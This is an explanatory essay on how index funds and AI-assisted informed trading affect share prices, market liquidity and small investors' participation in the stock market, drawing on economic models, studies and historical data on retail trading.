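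They will do it only at a higher price, because they are taking on more risk. If the company were small, the extra risk would hardly matter, because the bet would be one of hundreds of small ones whose gains and losses tend to cancel out. A bet against one of the largest companies in the country is too big for the others to offset.

The higher price then makes the bet riskier. If the hedge funds are short 10 million shares, a 5% rise costs them $50 million when the price is $100 and $60 million when it is $120. They therefore require an even higher price to keep the bet, and the process repeats until the price settles. A mutual fund manager who must stay close to an index has a similar problem, because holding less of a giant company than the index does becomes riskier as the company's share price rises.

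Jiang and colleagues simulated a market of 1,686 companies in which passive investors grew from 10% to 60% of all investors, entirely because people switched from active funds. The table shows how much prices changed.

| Index and investors | Six largest companies | 750 smallest companies | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index covers every company | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Index covers only the 186 largest | +6.0% | −0.4% | +1.5% |
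| Same index, and enthusiasts own 30% of half the companies | +10.0% if popular, +2.1% if not | −0.4% | +1.5% |

In the first row, active and passive investors hold the same portfolio, so switching from active to index funds doesn't affect prices. In the other rows, switching changes the demand for particular companies, which changes their prices. The whole market rises even though no new money has entered it.

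In the study's S&P 500 data from 1996 to 2020, the 50 largest companies beat the index by an extra 0.53 percentage points in quarters when index funds bought unusually large amounts (one standard deviation more than average). The ten largest beat it by an extra 0.69 points and the 200 largest by only 0.15, as one would expect if the effect grows with company size.

Rising prices at large companies might have attracted money to index funds, rather than money flowing into index funds raising those prices. Two further tests make this less likely. Many Americans invest part of each pay cheque in index funds at the start of the month, whatever the market is doing, and the largest companies also tended to beat the index at that time. Flows into funds that track the S&P 600, an index of small companies, had no detectable effect on its largest members. The theory predicts this because those companies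 aren't large compared with the whole economy.

The estimate implies that index money made the 50 largest companies rise a cumulative 29% more than the index over 25 years. In the simulated market, the gap was at most about 4%. Jiang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference: fewer investors may be truly active than they assumed, and part of the effect they measured may reverse later.

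On their own, index flows also explain only about 9% of the quarter-to-quarter variation in how the 50 largest companies did against the index. Those 50, chosen afresh each quarter, lagged the index by an average of 0.17 points a quarter over the whole period. If the estimate is right, they would have lagged by about 0.46 points without the flows, so something else held them back by more than index money lifted them.

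Profits are the main rival explanation for the size of today's largest companies. By April 2024 the six largest, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, made up about 24% of the value of all listed American companies. According to their annual reports, Microsoft's yearly profit rose from $44 billion in 2020 to $102 billion in 2025, Alphabet's from $40 billion in 2020 to $100 billion in 2024, and Nvidia's from $4 billion to $73 billion in two financial years. If investors pay the same price per dollar of profit, a company that multiplies its profit by 2.3, as Microsoft did, becomes 2.3 times as valuable. A 29% effect spread over 25 years is small by comparison.

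The two explanations can overlap, since a company with an inflated share price can raise money more cheaply and so may grow faster. The theory also predicts the strongest effect for giant companies that are already popular, as the leading AI companies are. But the data stop in 2020, before the AI boom, so they don't show how much index money has added since.

### How far other investors make up for those who stop choosing

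When some investors stop looking for underpriced shares, others have more reason to look. If the others replaced all of that effort, index funds would have no effect on how prices are set. Haddad and colleagues estimated how much of it they replace.

An investor's elasticity is roughly the percentage by which she increases her holding when the price falls by 1%. An index investor's elasticity is zero. *The Rise of Passive Investing* (Huebner, 2024), a talk based on research that measures elasticity, gives a market average of about 0.4. At that level, someone buying 1% of a company pushes its price up by about 2.5% before enough other owners will sell.

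Suppose everyone starts out equally elastic and some investors become passive. The market's elasticity then falls by:

(1 − α) / (1 + α × χ)

Here α is the proportion of investors who remain active, and χ measures how strongly each investor reacts to the others. Haddad and colleagues estimated χ at about 3, meaning that if the market's elasticity drops by 0.1, an active investor raises her own by 0.3. If 30% of investors become passive, the formula gives a fall in market elasticity of 0.3 / (1 + 0.7 × 3), or about 10%. Without any reaction the fall would be 30%, so the remaining active investors offset about two-thirds of it.

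Active investors' share of the market fell from 81% to 59% between 2001 and 2020, and the researchers calculated that this lowered the elasticity of demand for stocks by 11%. If buying 1% of a company would have raised its price by 2.5% before the decline, it would now raise it by about 2.8%. The researchers expect lower elasticity to make prices more volatile and less informative.

Other investors don't fully compensate because research costs money, many funds have rules about what they may buy, and investors don't always notice when others stop doing research. The calculation assumes that investors who became passive were like the rest. If they were already mostly copying the index, the effect was smaller. Haddad and colleagues checked this against what happened to individual shares, including when companies joined an index, and again found that about a third of the effect remained.

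Demand is less elastic for shares of large companies, apparently because investors are reluctant to change positions that already make up much of their portfolio. The same proportional inflow therefore moves Apple's price more than a small company's. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' result, which was reached in a different way. When asked whether this amounts to a bubble in large companies, Huebner said he didn't know.

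### How small investors came to own the market

More American households own shares than in 1989, mainly because of cheap funds and workplace pensions. The proportion who hold individual companies' shares has risen only slightly. In a typical workplace pension, the employer takes a contribution out of each pay cheque and sends it to funds that the worker chose once or never chose, so the worker doesn't have to open a brokerage account or decide when to buy. Mutual funds in retirement accounts grew from 1.3% of households' financial assets in 1990 to 10.2% in 2025.

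The number of households that own mutual funds rose from 50.3 million in 2005 to 72.7 million in 2025. The share of middle-income households that own them rose from 43% to 57%, according to the Investment Company Institute's *ICI Report Shows Mutual Funds Key Driver of Expanding Pool* (2025). According to the institute's *2026 Investment Company Fact Book* (2026), households own 94% of the money in long-term mutual funds, so most of what fund managers control belongs to small savers.

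The timing suggests that pensions did more than index funds to bring small investors into the stock market. Most of the rise in share ownership came between 1989 and 2001, when index funds were tiny (0.44% of the American market in 1993). The new owners mostly bought active funds, and in 2000 equity mutual funds still charged 0.99% on average. Index funds grew large later, when ownership was rising much more slowly. Their clearer benefit was letting households keep more of the return.

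Lower costs could still have drawn in some people who would otherwise have stayed out of the market. Bond and García (2021), in *The equilibrium consequences of indexing*, model the choice between staying out, paying a small cost to trade only an index fund, and paying a larger cost to trade every share. People in the model differ in how much they know about companies, and they also trade for reasons other than profit, such as reducing a risk that comes with their job.

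Suppose four people have information scores of 10, 8, 6 and 2. At first, the three best informed trade both the index and individual shares, and the fourth stays out, so the average score is 8 in both groups of traders. Then index funds become cheaper. The person who scores 2 buys one, and the person who scores 6 stops picking individual shares but still trades the index. The index now has four traders with an average score of 6.5, and only two people, with an average of 9, still pick shares.

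Both changes are self-reinforcing. An investor does better when the people she trades with know less, so the newcomer makes the index more attractive to other poorly informed people, and more join. Picking shares becomes harder for anyone who isn't well informed, so more of them stop. The overall market price becomes less accurate, while the prices of companies relative to one another become more accurate.

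Index investors gain from the lower cost and from trading with less informed investors. The best-informed investors may gain or lose. They earn more by timing the whole market but find it harder to profit from choosing shares, because the remaining share-pickers are nearly as well informed as they are. Bond and García's result depends on investors differing mainly in information, but it gives a reason why direct share-picking could shrink while ownership grows, without leaving those who switch worse off.

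### How far the parallel with AI trading goes

Fixed costs favour large firms in both index funds and AI trading, and in both a cheap automated service replaces expensive human judgement. The results differ because the gains go to different groups.

The largest index managers control far more money than any trading firm but earn little on it. Index funds held $19.1 trillion at the end of 2025. Index equity ETFs charged 0.14% on average, the highest average the Investment Company Institute reports for index funds. If every index fund had charged that much, they would have taken in about $27 billion that year, roughly two-thirds of what Jane Street alone made from trading. Savers can easily compare S&P 500 funds, which forces managers to pass on most of their cost savings. Nobody can compare secret trading models that way, and a firm that trades with its own money has no clients to share the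 gains with.

An index fund also has no information advantage over the people it trades with, so a market maker that sells to one faces little adverse selection. An AI trader, by contrast, profits from having better information, and its gains on a forecast come from the people it trades with.

Index funds can even lose out to other traders, because index providers announce changes in advance and so make the funds' purchases easy to predict. The S&P 500's provider announced in November 2020 that Tesla would join the index, and Tesla's value rose by 50% in about a month around its entry, according to a 2022 presentation by Jiang and colleagues. Funds that waited until the last day to buy, as index funds usually do, paid the higher price. A trader with a better forecasting program would be well placed to profit from such purchases.

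In Bond and García's model, cheap indexing attracts poorly informed investors, which makes the market better for others like them. Their results also imply that when one group of investors becomes better informed, everyone who trades with them is worse off. AI trading fits this second case, at least while only some firms have it, so it could drive out small investors who still trade against those firms.

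## Why might small investors leave a market full of AI traders?

Someone who buys an index fund and holds it for decades hardly ever trades against better-informed investors, but economists have described how those investors could still drive her out of the market. Better-informed investors can raise the cost of each trade, which mainly hurts people who trade often. They can also bid up share prices until the expected return is too low for the risk, which affects even people who rarely trade. Distrust may also keep people out of a market where they would have done well.

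### How informed traders drive out uninformed ones

Suppose a share is worth either $99 or $101, with equal chance, and some traders know which. They buy when it is worth $101 and sell when it is worth $99. Everyone else trades for unrelated reasons, such as having a pay cheque to invest, and the market maker can't tell the two groups apart. It buys at $100 − h and sells at $100 + h, so it earns h from each uninformed trader and loses 1 − h to each informed one. If a fraction m of traders are informed, it breaks even when:

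(1 − m) × h = m × (1 − h), which simplifies to h = m

The bid-ask spread is therefore 2m dollars. If 10 of every 100 traders are informed, the spread is 20 cents, and each of the 90 uninformed traders loses an average of 10 cents a share. If 40 of the 90 leave, 10 of the remaining 60 traders are informed, and the spread rises to about 33 cents. If each informed trader trades one share, their combined profit falls only from $9 to $8.33, but 50 uninformed traders now pay for it instead of 90.

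How many uninformed investors leave depends on how much they want to trade. Suppose trading is worth 8 cents a share to 40 of them, 15 cents to another 30, and 50 cents to the last 20, who perhaps need cash urgently. The market starts with five informed traders, and then five AI firms enter.

| Stage | Informed traders | Uninformed traders | Spread | Cost per share to the uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
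| Before the AI firms | 5 | 90 | 10.5 cents | 5.3 cents |
| AI firms arrive | 10 | 90 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| The 8-cent group leaves | 10 | 50 | 33 cents | 17 cents |
| The 15-cent group leaves | 10 | 20 | 67 cents | 33 cents |

Traders stop leaving at that point, because the last 20 still gain more from trading than it costs them. The exodus would also be hard to reverse. If the five AI firms shut down, the remaining 20 uninformed traders would face five informed ones and pay 20 cents a share, still too much for any of the 70 who left to return alone. If all 70 came back together, each would pay 5.3 cents a share and be better off than if they had stayed out.

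The example exaggerates the cost of trading a large company's shares, where the spread is often only a cent or two. It also assumes that AI adds informed traders, but AI may help market makers avoid them. An investor's loss also depends on how often they trade. At a spread of 33 cents, someone who buys a $100 share and sells it 30 years later loses 33 cents, while someone who buys and sells it every month loses about $4 a year, or 4% of its price. Wider spreads would therefore cut the retail trading share well before they reduced ownership participation.

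American retail investors also avoid part of the cost, because wholesalers fill most of their orders away from the exchanges. If only 1% of those orders are informed, the break-even spread on them is 2 cents, however many AI firms trade on the exchange. Pension funds and mutual funds mostly trade without this protection, so small investors who save through them bear some of the cost as lower returns.

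### Fast and slow investors

*Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2015) models a similar process among institutions that can pay for a high-speed market connection. Shares trade on many venues, and a fast connection helps an investor find a good price before it disappears, which benefits her and whoever she trades with. She also gets market information before slower investors do, so they lose money when they trade with her. An institution that buys the connection weighs its own gain against the price but ignores the losses of others, so institutions as a group spend too much on speed.

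In a 2020 presentation of the theory, Biais and colleagues showed that once many investors are fast, each additional fast investor hurts slow investors more than other fast ones. The advantage of being fast then grows as more investors become fast, until the slow ones stop trading. Under some conditions, the market can settle with either no fast investors or only fast ones, and in neither case would any investor want to switch alone. An earlier paper, *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, found that the same amount of algorithmic trading could produce either a normal market or one that excludes slow traders, with sharp jumps in how far each trade moves the price. It offered this as a possible explanation of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes.

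The theory supports allowing some fast trading. A complete ban does worse than offering two kinds of market, one open to fast traders and one closed to them. A single market with a tax on investment in speed does better than either. Wholesalers already give American retail orders something like the closed market.

AI forecasts may drive small investors out of the market less than fast trading does. In Shimao's model, less-equipped investors learn more from prices as AI spreads, but a slow investor can't learn anything useful from a price that changed a millisecond ago. It matters how quickly investors learn from prices in practice, and the satellite study below gives some evidence on this.

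### When shares stop being worth holding

People who buy and hold shares pay the spread once, but depend on the shares' return for as long as they own them. They accept more risk than they would with a savings account because they expect to earn more. If that extra return shrinks or the risk grows, some will decide that investing isn't worth the risk.

*Who Benefits from Financial Innovation?* (Mihet, 2020) models this choice for households with different amounts of wealth. A household can keep all its money in a safe account. It can pay a fixed cost to hold shares without special information, roughly as index fund investors do. Or it can pay more to find and hire a well-informed manager, such as a hedge fund. Because the costs are fixed, the poorest households stay out, those in the middle invest without information, and the richest hire managers.

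A simplified version of the condition for entering the market is:

smallest wealth worth investing = 2 × ρ × F / S²

F is the money and time the household spends each year to take part, and ρ measures how much the household dislikes risk. S is the Sharpe ratio, the extra return on shares over a safe account, divided by the shares' volatility (how much their returns vary from year to year).

Suppose ρ is 4, F is $100, and shares have a volatility of 20% and return on average 6 percentage points a year more than a safe account. The Sharpe ratio is 0.3, and the smallest wealth worth investing is 2 × 4 × $100 / 0.09, or about $8,900. A household with that much would put 37.5% of it into shares and expect to earn an extra $200 a year. Because the household dislikes risk, that uncertain $200 is worth the same to it as a certain $100, which just covers its costs.

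| Yearly cost of taking part | Sharpe ratio 0.3 | Sharpe ratio 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $8,900 | $20,000 |
| $25 | $2,200 | $5,000 |

A lower Sharpe ratio raises the threshold for investing, so some households leave the market. Cheaper access has the opposite effect. The Sharpe ratio is the extra return divided by volatility, so it would fall from 0.3 to 0.2 if the extra return dropped from 6 points to 4, or if volatility rose from 20% to 30%.

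Better-informed investors can lower the ratio because they face less uncertainty and so want to hold more shares at any given price. The number of shares is fixed, so this extra demand raises the price. Uninformed households must pay the higher price without the information that justified it. More informative prices also help these households by reducing their uncertainty, but in Mihet's model the harm from the higher price is greater, and the poorest shareholders leave.

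In Mihet's formal results, cheaper information raises both the average extra return on shares and the variance of returns. Uninformed investors are then worse off because the risk grows faster than the reward. Her verbal explanation, that informed investors push prices up and so reduce the return left for the uninformed, is therefore too strong.

The model also connects participation to concentration among fund managers. If research on companies gets cheaper, more informed managers enter and fees fall. If finding a good manager gets cheaper for investors, the combined revenue of informed managers grows but their number falls, because prices become so accurate that additional managers would have little left to discover. Uninformed households leave the market in both cases. AI that does research and AI that helps rich families choose a hedge fund could therefore both drive out small investors,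 but the first could increase the number of managers and the second could reduce it.

Small investors may also stay in the market but retreat to its safer parts. *Investor Sophistication and Capital Income Inequality* (Kacperczyk, Nosal and Stevens, 2015) models a market where all investors can learn about assets, but sophisticated investors can learn more. In the model, technology improves everyone's ability to learn, and sophisticated investors benefit most.

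Suppose research makes a sophisticated investor's forecasts 2.7 times as precise and an ordinary investor's 1.2 times as precise. If both can process twice as much information, the model's formula raises these figures to 7.4 and 1.5. The sophisticated investor invests far more based on her forecasts, and prices adjust to her buying. The ordinary investor finds the shares she has bought less attractive and moves his money into safer assets.

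Sophisticated investors in the model start with the most volatile shares, where information is worth most, and later expand into calmer ones. Kacperczyk and colleagues found the same pattern in American data from 1989 to 2012. They set the model's parameters using the first half of the period and tested it on the second half. Sophisticated investors earned about 2.8 percentage points a year more than others in the model and about 3 points more in the data. Most of the gap came from moving into the right shares at the right time, and less from taking more risk on average.

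In the 2019 version of their paper, Kacperczyk and colleagues report that technological progress lowers returns across the market, whereas the average extra return rises in Mihet's model. Unsophisticated households hold fewer risky assets in both, so researchers can't tell from the average return on shares alone whether informed investors are crowding others out.

### Cheaper access and cheaper data

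American share ownership grew quickly in the 1990s, then stalled and fell after the mid-2000s, even though investing kept getting cheaper. If only access costs mattered, ownership should have kept growing. *The Participation Reversal Puzzle* (Mainardi, Mihet and Veldkamp, 2026) explains the reversal by separating two costs that technology has reduced. Access costs are the money and time a person needs to hold or trade shares. Data costs are what it takes to learn something useful about what the shares are worth.

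Lower data costs help wealthy investors most, because they have more money to invest on each forecast. As data get cheaper, they learn more and bid up prices, and the risk-adjusted return for uninformed households falls. Households that barely found shares worth holding leave first. Lower access costs, by contrast, help small investors most, because a $100 saving matters more to someone with $5,000 than to someone with $5 million.

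A family with $3,000 illustrates both effects under the formula above. When taking part costs $100 a year, the threshold is $8,900 and the family stays out. When the cost drops to $25, the threshold drops to $2,200 and the family buys shares. Cheaper data then help richer investors, which lowers the Sharpe ratio to 0.2 and raises the threshold to $5,000, so the family sells even though its own cost has not risen. If a free trading app later cuts the cost to $10, the threshold falls to $2,000 and the family buys again.

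Mainardi and colleagues use the Survey of Consumer Finances to see which American families own risky assets. They draw on data from Addepar, a platform that wealth advisers use to track clients' portfolios, to see what mostly rich investors hold and earn. The households that left were in the middle of the wealth distribution. This fits the theory, because many of the poorest had never entered and the richest could afford information. Better-informed investors earned higher returns and held riskier portfolios, as the theory also predicts.

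In one model, technological change accounts for an estimated 49% of the fall in participation after 2007 and explains the rise after Covid. Participation fell by four percentage points on the Federal Reserve's broadest measure, so technology would account for about two of those points, or two families in every hundred.

That estimate depends on the model being right, since nobody observed two families in every hundred selling because rich investors had better data. The study also covers technology much broader than AI. Ownership reached its low point in 2013, almost a decade before ChatGPT, and much of the cheap data of those years came from faster computers and electronic records. The study supports the claim that better-informed traders can drive households out, but AI trading would have this effect only if it widened the information gap in the same way.

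Hedge funds adopted generative AI quickly between 2022 and 2025, so according to the theory, ownership should have fallen unless access also became cheaper. Ownership did fall, but only by two points, and a change that small could easily have happened without AI.

### The 2008 crash and household incomes

The financial crisis is the obvious alternative explanation for the fall in stock ownership after 2007. Much of the exit was sudden. In a panel that followed the same households from 2007 to 2009, ownership dropped from 49.0% to 46.4%, and 31.3% of those that held shares outside retirement accounts in 2007 no longer did in 2009. Share prices and employment also fell abruptly in those two years, but data costs did not.

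*Stock Market Ownership Transitions* finds that American households' entry into and exit from the stock market are closely related to changes in their income and wealth. Among retired people, changes in wealth mattered but changes in income didn't. From 1999 to 2019, entry rates were about 11.8% and exit rates about 7.5%, so an overall change of two or three points can hide much larger movements in each direction. A simulation of lifetime saving did not match these movements when a cost of taking part was the only obstacle to owning shares. Adding the possibility of a stock market crash improved the fit for middle-aged and retired people, and adding greater income risk improved it for the young.

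Middle-wealth households might therefore have left the market because they lost jobs or because prices collapsed. In *Asset Demand of U.S. Households*, Mainardi and four other economists found that less wealthy households sell American shares when the market falls, while the wealthiest buy them. That alone could produce part of the pattern in *The Participation Reversal Puzzle*. The wealthy would earn more because they had bought cheaply from people who needed money or feared further losses, even if they knew no more about the companies than the sellers did.

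Ownership recovered from 49% in 2013 to 53% in 2019, before the pandemic boom in trading apps, as one would expect if households had left because of the crisis and returned as their finances improved. Cheaper data should have kept pushing them out, so the data-cost explanation holds only if access costs fell fast enough to offset that effect. Both explanations are probably partly right, since Mainardi and colleagues attribute only half of the fall in ownership to technology. That estimate is harder to defend than the general mechanism, because the crash and the spread of cheap data affected the same households at about the same time.

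### Evidence that the information gap matters

Data on Italian households provide a more direct test of whether technology widens the gap between investors. *FinTech, Investor Sophistication, and Financial Portfolio Choices* (Gambacorta, Gambacorta and Mihet, 2023) uses Bank of Italy survey data from 2004 to 2020 and measures sophistication by financial literacy, or how well people understand basic financial ideas. As financial technology improved, more and less literate investors grew further apart in both their returns and the share of their portfolios they put into risky assets.

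According to Gambacorta and colleagues, these results account for differences in age, gender, attitude to risk and access to remote banking. Literate people may still differ in ways the survey misses, such as having friends who work in finance. The gaps narrowed only when the technology was open to everyone and people had a similar ability to use it. Giving everyone the same app may therefore do little for those who don't understand what it shows them. The study measured returns and portfolios, so it doesn't show that less literate people left the market.

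*Financial Technology and the Inequality Gap* (Mihet, 2025) reaches a related conclusion from theory. Making it easier to take part in the market reduces inequality, while subsidising information alone can increase it, because investors who already trade on information gain the most.

In the closest case to AI trading, investors could buy satellite counts of the cars outside American shops. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025) studied the effects in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*. A fuller car park suggests higher sales weeks before the shop's owner announces its results. Software counted the cars and people checked the counts. The data covered 67,078 locations of 44 large retailers, including Walmart and Target, from 2011 to 2017.

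Access to the images cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, before the cost of staff to process them. Shares in retailers with an unusual drop in parked cars trailed the market by nearly 3% in the three days around their results, after subtracting the cost of borrowing the shares to bet against them. Shares in retailers whose car parks had filled beat the market by 1.6%. A fund that bet $10 million against the first group would have earned nearly $300,000, perhaps enough to pay for a year of data. An individual who had the same images and bet $10,000 would have earned nearly $300.

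Katona and colleagues studied retailers before and after satellite coverage of them began, and compared them with similar retailers that had no coverage. After coverage began, short sellers became better at picking retailers that were about to report bad results, while individual investors' purchases became less informative about the coming results. Individuals were net buyers of the bad-news retailers' shares, so they were often buying as the short sellers were selling. They couldn't easily copy the short sellers, because the public figures on short selling came out only twice a month, after a delay.

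Bid-ask spreads also widened around the results of the retailers with coverage, and trades moved prices further, as the $99-or-$101 example would predict. Prices didn't absorb the information any faster at first, but gradually did so as more investors bought such data. Uninformed investors therefore faced higher costs immediately, while the more accurate prices that might have made up for them came later.

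This is good evidence for the adverse-selection part of the argument, but it covers only a few days around each earnings announcement at 44 companies. Someone who bought shares in one of these retailers and kept them for ten years would hardly notice a few cents of extra spread, and an index fund investor would notice even less. Katona and colleagues measured how individuals traded, so their results don't show whether those who lost money stopped investing or kept losing.

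### Trust

People can also stay away because they think others will cheat them. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales studied this in *Trusting the Stock Market* (2008). In a simple version of their argument, a person believes there is a probability p that she will lose everything to fraud. She buys shares only if:

(1 − p) × (1 + expected return on shares) > 1 + return on a safe account

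If the expected return is 8% on shares and 3% on a safe account, an investor stays out of the market when she thinks the chance of being cheated is above about 4.6%. Someone who puts that chance at one in twenty would therefore own no shares, however much money she had. Distrust can explain why some rich people own no shares, which fixed costs can't because they are trivial to the rich.

Guiso and his co-authors found in Dutch and Italian survey data that people who trusted others were more likely to own shares and that, among shareholders, trusting people put more of their money into shares. In the Dutch data, the difference in the probability of owning shares was about half the average probability. The survey question asked about trust in people generally, not in financial firms or computers. Distrust could cause people to avoid shares, but bad experiences with money could also cause distrust,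 so it is hard to say how much ownership would rise if people became more trusting.

AI trading could reduce trust in markets even while making them cheaper to use. A saver might hear that machines win every trade and conclude that shares are a bad investment. Yet she would place perhaps two orders in her life and lose a few cents on each, so avoiding shares would cost her far more than trading against the machines.

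Michael Lewis's 2014 book *Flash Boys*, about high-frequency trading, popularised the claim that the US stock market was rigged. Yet the Federal Reserve's measure of stock ownership was three percentage points higher in 2016 than in 2013, and Gallup's was the same in both years. The book may still have kept some people out of the market, with the effect on the totals hidden by the economic recovery. Many people can also believe that the market is rigged while part of every pay cheque still goes into a pension fund, so opinion polls about rigging are a poor guide to who will sell.

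Another problem with asking people directly whether AI traders worry them is that the question suggests the worry. Duraj, Grunow and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Rethinking the Stock Market Participation Puzzle*, a study of share ownership in general. They interviewed German investors and non-investors about money without mentioning investing at first, so that people could raise their own reasons for avoiding shares. They then checked the results with a representative survey of more than 7,000 people. The same method would work for AI. If hardly anyone brought up algorithms unprompted, fear of them probably isn't keeping many people out of the market.

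In an IBM laboratory experiment that Das and colleagues published in 2001, trading programs consistently made larger gains than the people they traded with. Farjam and Kirchkamp reported in *Bubbles in Hybrid Markets* (2018) that price bubbles were clearly smaller when people expected algorithms to be present, so by this measure the market worked better. But the participants in both experiments had already agreed to trade, so neither experiment could detect people who would rather not trade.

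None of these studies of spreads, returns or trust measured whether AI trading itself puts people off. To do that, a study would have to separate the fear of AI from everything else that changes as AI trading becomes more common. Researchers could, for example, tell a random half of a broker's new customers how much trading AI does, tell the other half nothing, and compare how many in each group had bought shares a year later.

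## Did small investors leave when trading became electronic?

US history is rough evidence against the fear that electronic trading drives small investors out. People still did most of the dealing in the early 1990s, and by 2024 computer programs handled about 70% of trading in US shares. The proportion of families owning shares rose from 37% in 1992 to 56% in 2025, and individuals' share of trading volume has nearly doubled since 2010. Ownership fell for several years after 2007, but the financial crisis explains that better than electronic trading does. Cheaper access brought many people in, but those who went on to trade often did badly.

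### How trading became free

Until 1975 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) fixed minimum commissions, the fees brokers charge for each order. Online brokers began a new round of price cuts in the 1990s. DLJ Direct pioneered online investing in 1988, and within ten years more than 50 firms offered it, according to Bogan (2006), in *Stock Market Participation and the Internet*. At Charles Schwab, a large American broker, online orders grew from less than a quarter of daily trades in 1995 to more than 80% in 2002.

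In October 2000, Schwab charged $144 for a 1,000-share order placed through an employee and $29.95 for the same order online. Ameritrade charged $8 online. The online fee was the same for any order of up to 1,000 shares, so small investors paid a larger percentage of what they traded. Someone who bought $1,000 of shares online at Schwab paid 3% to buy them and another 3% to sell, so the shares had to rise by about 6% before she made any money.

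Robinhood, a phone app, had offered free trades since 2015, and by 2017 Schwab had cut its online fee to $4.95. In October 2019 Schwab, TD Ameritrade and E*Trade dropped their commissions to zero within days of each other. Payments from the wholesalers that fill their customers' orders replaced part of the lost income. More brokers then began to sell fractions of shares. At the end of 2019 one Amazon share cost about $1,800, more than many beginners had to invest, but a fraction of a share could cost a few dollars.

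Frequent trading still required a large account. From 2001, American rules required at least $25,000 in any account that allowed borrowing and was regularly used to buy and sell the same shares within a day. Virtu (2026) reports that the SEC approved a change to the day-trading limit in April 2026.

Algorithmic trading saved small investors much less than the price war between brokers did. The working-paper version of *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) examines the NYSE's switch to automatic quotes. In the largest companies' shares, an investor who wanted to trade at once paid an average of 1.68 cents a share, measured from the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices, or about $17 on 1,000 shares. The switch lowered that by roughly 5%, or 80 cents. An individual who bought 1,000 shares at Schwab could save $114 by ordering online.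 Later growth in algorithmic trading may have saved more, but the whole cost was only about $17. Algorithms probably helped individuals more by making it cheap for wholesalers to fill small orders.

### Did cheaper access bring in new owners?

Bogan tested this on 3,774 American households whose members were aged 45 to 61 in 1992. She compared households that used computers in 1992 with those that didn't, assuming that computer users later gained most from online investing. She counted only shares held outside retirement accounts, so the growth of workplace pensions doesn't directly affect the result.

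| Households owning shares | 1992 | 2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer users | 42.5% | 46.6% | +4.1 points |
| Others | 24.4% | 27.6% | +3.2 points |

Among households with similar income, wealth and education, and the same ownership status in 1992, computer users were seven percentage points more likely to own shares in 2002, with a statistical uncertainty range of two to 11 points. Bogan calculated that the seven-point difference was as large as the effect of an extra $27,000 of household income.

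This estimate seems to overstate the internet's effect. In the raw figures, share ownership grew only 0.9 points more among computer users than among other households. The seven-point estimate compares households that started from the same position. Among households without shares in 1992, those with a computer were more likely to buy some over the next ten years, but they may have been the kind of household that would have bought shares anyway. In an earlier version of the paper, Bogan compared the changes directly and found no significant growth in the computer users' lead.

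Better evidence comes from Norway, where a public programme changed people's internet use for reasons largely unrelated to their interest in shares. Hvide, Meling and colleagues (2024) found in *Broadband Internet and the Stock Market Investments of Individual Investors* that internet use caused a substantial increase in stock market participation, mostly because more people bought funds. Existing investors also moved towards funds, which spread their risk and raised their Sharpe ratios. They did not trade shares more often.

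### Online company filings

Company information also became cheaper. Until 1993, American companies sent their financial reports to the SEC on paper, and the public could read them free only in reference rooms in Washington, New York and Chicago. The SEC received about 700,000 paper filings a year and sometimes lost them, according to Gomez (2020). Between April 1993 and May 1996, it moved companies to EDGAR, an online database, in ten groups.

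In *Informing the Market*, Gao and Huang (2018) used this schedule to compare companies already filing online with those still filing on paper. They used the trading records of individual customers at a large discount broker to see what these people bought in the 20 trading days after a company announced its profits. Heavy buying became a better sign that a share would do well after the company moved online. A one-standard-deviation increase in individuals' net buying then predicted a return over the next three months that was 1.1 percentage points higher than the same increase had predicted before the move. The change did not appear in a test that used dates before the real rollout, and it remained when they matched companies with similar ones that had not yet switched.

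Customers who traded online made up only 12% of the sample but accounted for most of the improvement. The rest had the same legal right to read the filings but gained little. Gomez argues that wider access can widen the information gap between groups of investors and so harm some of them. EDGAR probably widened the gap among individuals, while helping the best-equipped of them catch up with professionals.

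### Individuals' share of trading

Retail trading has no official count because the public record of trades doesn't show who placed the orders. Banks and research firms estimate it using different methods. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that individuals accounted for 20.1% of American share trading in the third quarter of 2025, according to LendEDU. That was nearly double the share in 2010 and well above the 15.8% average since then. The only higher figure came in early 2021.

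The surge of 2020 and 2021 began only a few months after commissions ended, but much else happened at the same time. People were stuck at home in the pandemic, the government sent them money, and share prices recovered quickly from the crash of March 2020. In January 2021, individuals who had organised on internet forums helped drive the shares of GameStop, a struggling chain of video game shops, from under $20 to a peak of $483. Several brokers then restricted purchases. Free trading made it easier for individuals to take part, but it is hard to say how much of the surge would have happened if each trade had still cost $4.95.

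The period after lockdowns and stimulus payments ended is more informative. Hedge funds began to use generative AI, yet the retail share of trading returned almost to its record. SIFMA's *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 21% for all of 2025, up from about 10% historically.

According to OnInvest (2026), JPMorgan analysts estimated that the share fell to 17% in the first quarter of 2026, a four-year low, and expected it to recover in the second quarter. The most likely cause is market turmoil. Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Sees Retail Exodus Setting Stage for S&P Run* (2026) reports that individual customers of Citadel Securities, a wholesaler, sold more than they bought in one week around the start of April, for only the 18th time since January 2020. This followed weeks of volatility caused by rising oil prices and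 the war in Iran.

Other investors also traded more, which lowers the retail share even if individuals trade as much as before. SIFMA reports average volume of 20.0 billion shares a day in February 2026, 28% more than a year earlier. If individuals made up 21% of the earlier volume and 17% of the later one, they traded about 3.3 billion shares a day in 2025 and 3.4 billion in 2026. This calculation combines estimates from two firms, so it shows only that a falling share needn't mean individuals traded less.

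Webull, a trading app, had a record quarter after the day-trading rule changed. Moadel (2026), in *Webull Rockets 13% on Record Quarter as Day-Trader Rule Change Fuels Volume*, attributes the record to existing customers trading more rather than to a surge in new accounts.

### Investing from bank accounts

Bank records are better for identifying new investors. *Retail Investors on the Rise* (2026), by the American non-profit Commonwealth with the JPMorganChase Institute and the BlackRock Foundation, uses records from more than 25 million Chase current accounts. It counts people as investors if they moved money from their account to an outside investment account, and it focuses on the roughly ten million customers in the lower two-fifths by income.

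| Median take-home pay | Investing, 2015–2019 | Investing, 2020–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| About $29,000 | 6% | 17% |
| About $51,000 | 9% | 24% |

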